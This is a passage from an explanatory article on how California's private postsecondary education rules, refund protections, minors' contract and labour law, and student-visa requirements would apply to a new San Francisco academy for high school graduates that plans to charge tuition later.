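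The academy meets the first part of the definition, since it will teach high school graduates on a campus in San Francisco. But the founding class pays no tuition and rents rooms from third parties, so it appears to pay no institutional charge. A small fee probably wouldn't bring the academy under the act, which exempts schools that award no degrees, charge no more than $2,500 in total for their programmes and take no state or federal student aid.

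Taking shares in students' companies might change it. Lambda School relied on income-share agreements, and the bureau still fined it $75,000 in 2019 for operating without approval. If the academy required students to hand over shares in return for their places, the bureau could argue that this was a charge too. The academy could defend an investment much more easily if students were free to refuse it.

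The law may be one reason the first year is free. If it charges nothing, the academy can open in September 2027 without waiting for approval, then show the bureau a working school when it applies to charge tuition from 2028. This is an inference, and there are other good reasons to waive tuition. A new school with no graduates would struggle to charge $75,000 to people who could go to Stanford, and Minerva waived tuition for its first students even though it had an accredited partner.

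The founding class probably won't have the act's protections. Ordinary law still applies, including California's rules against false advertising, and students can enforce whatever the academy promises them in a contract. The academy would have no tuition to refund if it closed. But if it closed at the end of January 2028, a student with a twelve-month lease at $1,800 a month could still owe $12,600 in rent, unless the landlord found another tenant.

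### What a paid programme would have to do

To charge up to $90,000 a year, the academy would need the bureau's approval before it opened the programme. The act requires the bureau to check that a school can meet minimum standards, including suitable courses and facilities, qualified staff and enough money to keep its promises. State regulations also require current assets of at least 1.25 times current liabilities. With $42 million raised, the academy should pass the financial test easily. It wouldn't need accreditation, because California requires it only of schools that award degrees. A full approval lasts five years.

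Famous practitioners should qualify as teachers. Instructors in non-degree programmes need three years of experience, education and training in current practice in their subject, and Steven Sinofsky has far more than that in software. The design of the programme may cause more difficulty. The regulations require courses to have written objectives and learning outcomes, and qualified staff to evaluate whether students achieve them. The evaluation doesn't necessarily have to include exams, and the weekly reviews of students' Pursuits might be enough. But the academy would have to explain in advance what students should learn from projects they haven't yet chosen.

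It would also have to publish a catalogue. The 56-page catalogue that App Academy (2021), a coding school, produced for California describes its classrooms, equipment and online library. Readers can check a school's promises more easily in a catalogue than in a launch post.

The main financial protections for students who pay tuition would be these:

- **Changing their minds.** Students who cancel by the end of the first class, or within seven days of enrolling if that is later, get back everything except a deposit or application fee of up to $250.
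- **Leaving early.** A student who has completed 60 percent or less of the period they have paid for gets a refund in proportion to what remains. Someone who paid $30,000 for four months and left after one would get $22,500. Someone who left after three might get nothing.
- **Paying in advance.** The school can't demand more than one term or four months of tuition at a time until it has offered half the programme, although students may choose to pay earlier.
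- **Debts to an unapproved school.** A school can't enforce a student's promise to pay for a programme if it had no approval when the student signed.

If an approved school plans to close, it must give the bureau at least 30 days' notice and a plan for its students. It must either arrange for them to finish a comparable programme elsewhere at no extra cost or refund them in full, including for teaching they have already received. The academy would find it hard to arrange a comparable programme because few schools offer one.

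A bankrupt school can't pay refunds, so California also has a Student Tuition Recovery Fund, which can repay students who lose prepaid tuition when a school closes. It doesn't cover rent or food, and the law caps the fund at $25 million for the whole state. If the academy closed with 200 students who had each lost a year's tuition of $75,000, their claims would total $15 million.

Approved schools must also publish completion rates, job placement rates and salaries under common definitions, which makes it harder to advertise flattering numbers, as BloomTech did. A graduate generally counts as placed if they start work in their field within six months, but the placement rate excludes graduates who go on to an accredited or approved college. If 20 of 50 graduates went to university and 24 of the other 30 found suitable work, the academy would report a placement rate of 80 percent, although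 fewer than half the graduates took jobs. That would be reasonable for a school whose founders believe in college, as long as applicants knew how it calculated the rate.

The act expires unless the legislature renews it, and the 2022 renewal ran only to the start of 2027, so some of these rules could change before a paid programme opens.

### Students under 18 and students from abroad

Roytburg reported that the academy has no minimum age, so some of the first students may be minors living in rented rooms in a city where they know nobody. California lets high school graduates under 18 work adult hours without a permit, but federal law bars them from dangerous jobs, including those involving explosives and many power-driven machines. The federal rules could limit what a 17-year-old does on a co-op at Anduril.

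Minors can usually cancel a contract before they turn 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. A 17-year-old who signed away rights to a project could therefore probably take them back, and a landlord will want a parent to sign the lease. Younger students will also need supervision, because hundreds of adults will visit the campus as speakers and mentors and the class will spend a month abroad. The launch announcements don't specify who will be responsible for younger students in the evenings, or whether the academy will check the backgrounds of people who mentor them one-on-one.

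The academy accepts applications from abroad, but it probably can't sponsor student visas for its first class. To get an F-1 student visa, a person needs a place at an institution that the government has authorised to admit foreign students, as Academy of Art University explains to its applicants. Federal regulations require a school seeking that authorisation to show that it is already teaching, and the academy won't be teaching until September 2027. People admitted to the United States as visitors can't enrol in a course of study or take a paid co-op.

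The firm's other programmes leave visa problems to the participants. Alpha accepts only people who can already work full-time in the United States. The terms of an earlier programme, a16z's *Speedrun Games Startup School*, made participants "solely responsible" for working out whether taking part might break the conditions of their visas. An applicant from Seoul with no American work permit might get an O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, but would need a record of achievement that few eighteen-year-olds have, and an American employer or agent to apply for the visa.
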